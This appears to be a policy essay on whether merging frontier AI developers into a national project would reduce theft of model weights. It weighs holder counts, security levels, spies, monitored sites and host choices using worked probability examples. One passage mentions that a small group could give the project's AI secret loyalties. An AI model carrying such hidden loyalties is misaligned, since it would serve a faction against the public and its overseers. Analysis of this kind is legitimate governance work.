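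A merged project could use everyone's chips and get further ahead, which would make its weights more tempting to steal. Suppose three developers are each four months ahead of the open-weight baseline, and a state with one operation has a 60% chance of stealing weights. Its expected gain is 2.4 months. If a merger doubled the lead to eight months and cut the chance to 40%, the expected gain would rise to 3.2 months. The project would have to get the chance below 30% to make the state's expected gain smaller than it was before the merger.

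Another commenter objected that this compares a more capable project with less capable ones. At the same level of ability, a thief should want the weights equally badly whoever made them, so the project with better security would be safer. One of the essay's authors replied that a merger would itself give China more reason to believe that AGI mattered above all else and that the United States meant to dominate, so China might try harder to steal a model of the same ability. This is plausible, but how much difference it would make depends on how hard China is already trying. The distillation campaigns of 2026 suggest that Chinese companies, at least, were already strongly motivated.

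Forethought concludes that a merger would be more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the most skill and perhaps the most to gain. This weakens the case for a merger as an answer to the weakest-developer argument, because the hardest case in that argument is theft by a leading state.

A single project could also employ more people than the companies it replaced. In the author's example, a project with 1,000 staff replaces three companies with 100 each. If each employee independently had a 0.1% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would rise from 26% to 63%. Government vetting would have to make each employee less than a third as likely to be a spy to bring that chance back to 26%. The example overstates the danger if, as Aschenbrenner expects, only a few hundred of the project's staff can get near the weights.

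A merger also creates a single point of failure, because a state that stole the only project's weights would get the best model there was. With several developers, a state that steals from the least secure one may still end up months behind the best model.

### How secure the remaining holder is

Having fewer holders is of limited use if a state can easily steal from the ones that remain. In the invented figures used earlier, a state that attacked three holders at SL3 had a 94% chance of getting a model. Merging the three into one holder at SL3 would cut that to 60%, while keeping them separate and raising all three to SL5 would cut it to 9%. A merger at SL3 doesn't help against a state that can mount only one operation, because its chance is 60% either way.

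The security case for a merger therefore depends largely on whether merging is the only practical way to reach something like SL5. Aschenbrenner thinks it more or less is. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't provide strong security to several projects or require it of them, though it says it has no special expertise. In the forum discussion, one of the authors guessed that the government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5.

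That guess would cover the three developers with the most valuable closed models in autumn 2026. It would be wrong if the government had too few skilled people to protect three organisations at once, and there is little public evidence either way. The government could still start by helping each company vet staff and look for intruders, which would be useful whether or not it merged them later.

### Who would control the project

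Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and a small group could more easily give the AI secret loyalties or use it to seize control of the country.

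Aschenbrenner fears the opposite, that the head of a private company could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. He points out that we don't check the government's nuclear weapons by letting companies have their own, and he trusts the courts, Congress and the constitution more than any company's board. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, also objects to leaving such a dangerous technology to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

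To restrain a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress could set up a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before training a new model. Separate auditors would examine how the project managed risks, and staff could report concerns through a protected channel. The board and auditors wouldn't need copies of the weights, so they would add little to the risk of theft. Forethought doubts that such checks would hold once the project became extremely powerful.

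Some of Forethought's remedies would create new holders. One is to let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Giving each company the weights would undo the reduction in holders that the government had achieved by merging the developers. The companies could instead adapt the models on the project's servers, but the project could then cut them off, so they would be a weaker check on its power. Another proposal would make the leading developer sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that also counts better methods. Theft of those weights would matter less, since the models might be little better than ones anyone could download.

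If rival governments shared one AI project, there would be fewer potential thieves as well as fewer targets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which hostile countries could join by gradually matching one another's investments. The more each country invested, the less it could spare for a secret project of the same size. Members would have less reason to steal weights they could already use, but their scientists could take what they learned home to a secret national project. The paper also warns that an oppressive government might gain control of the shared project.

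### What milder versions remove

A national project would still need copies of the weights in several data centres to serve many users. A company can reduce its number of copies without merging with another developer.

| Change | Holders it removes | Cost in access | Cost in competition | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Competing developers | The government decides who can use the best models | No other Western developer at the frontier | Depends on checks within one government |
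| A few monitored sites | Other data centres with copies | Less spare capacity if a site fails | Developers must compete for space | Inspectors have fewer places to visit |
| No weights for partners | Hosts, vendors and customers with their own copies | Customers on isolated networks lose the model | Favours developers that own data centres | Fewer outsiders can study the weights |

The measure in the last row would suit Google much better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which rely on other companies for computing power. A strict rule against sharing weights with hosts could push the market towards the few companies that own both models and data centres. That would further reduce the number of holders, but it would be an odd result for a measure meant to avoid a merger.

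### A few monitored sites

Proposals for verifying international AI agreements could also limit the number of sites that hold a model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring the building closely. This is meant to let governments check every running copy of the model, but it would also leave fewer copies to steal.

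They also propose restricting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could answer questions in text but couldn't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Like the limit in the SL5 draft, this would also slow anyone trying to copy the weights out.

Private companies could own the sites. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, they could keep their large data centres where they are if they accepted monitoring. According to the paper, data centres with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find ones a tenth that size. A thief needs far fewer chips to run one stolen copy, so the treaty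 wouldn't expose every theft. But it would make it harder to run a huge number of copies in secret, which would reduce the theft's value.

If a developer kept its weights at 20 data centres and each had an independent 1% chance of losing them, the chance of at least one loss would be 18%. With three data centres it would be 3%. But an intruder who controlled a host's central systems might get into all of its data centres, in which case closing 17 of them would do little good. A treaty would also bring inspectors from rival governments into the buildings that held the weights. Scher and Thiergart propose doing some of the checks in data centres that both sides trust, but say most of the methods they describe need years of research before anyone can use them.

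### Fewer copies for partners

In October 2023, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only with Microsoft, and that other companies used its most capable models through an interface, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. By autumn 2026, Los Alamos had also received the weights of o3, and Amazon very probably had those of GPT-6 Astra.

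Going back to one host would be hard. RAND (2024) notes that customers expect these models to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A developer might instead delay the copies by serving a new model from its best-protected sites at first and giving it to other hosts later.

In the earlier example, a stolen copy starts four months ahead of the open-weight baseline. If the developer waited two months before giving hosts the weights, a copy stolen from them would start only two months ahead. The thief's total advantage (the average lead multiplied by its duration) would fall from 8 to 2. During those two months, the developer would have lower sales through those hosts, or slower service if its own sites were full.

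How much a developer gains by using fewer hosts also depends on which ones it drops. If three hosts have independent 2%, 5% and 20% chances of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss is 25.5%. Dropping the two safest hosts lowers that only to 20%, while dropping just the least secure lowers it to 6.9%. A developer that chose its hosts by price or sales could easily keep the least secure one.
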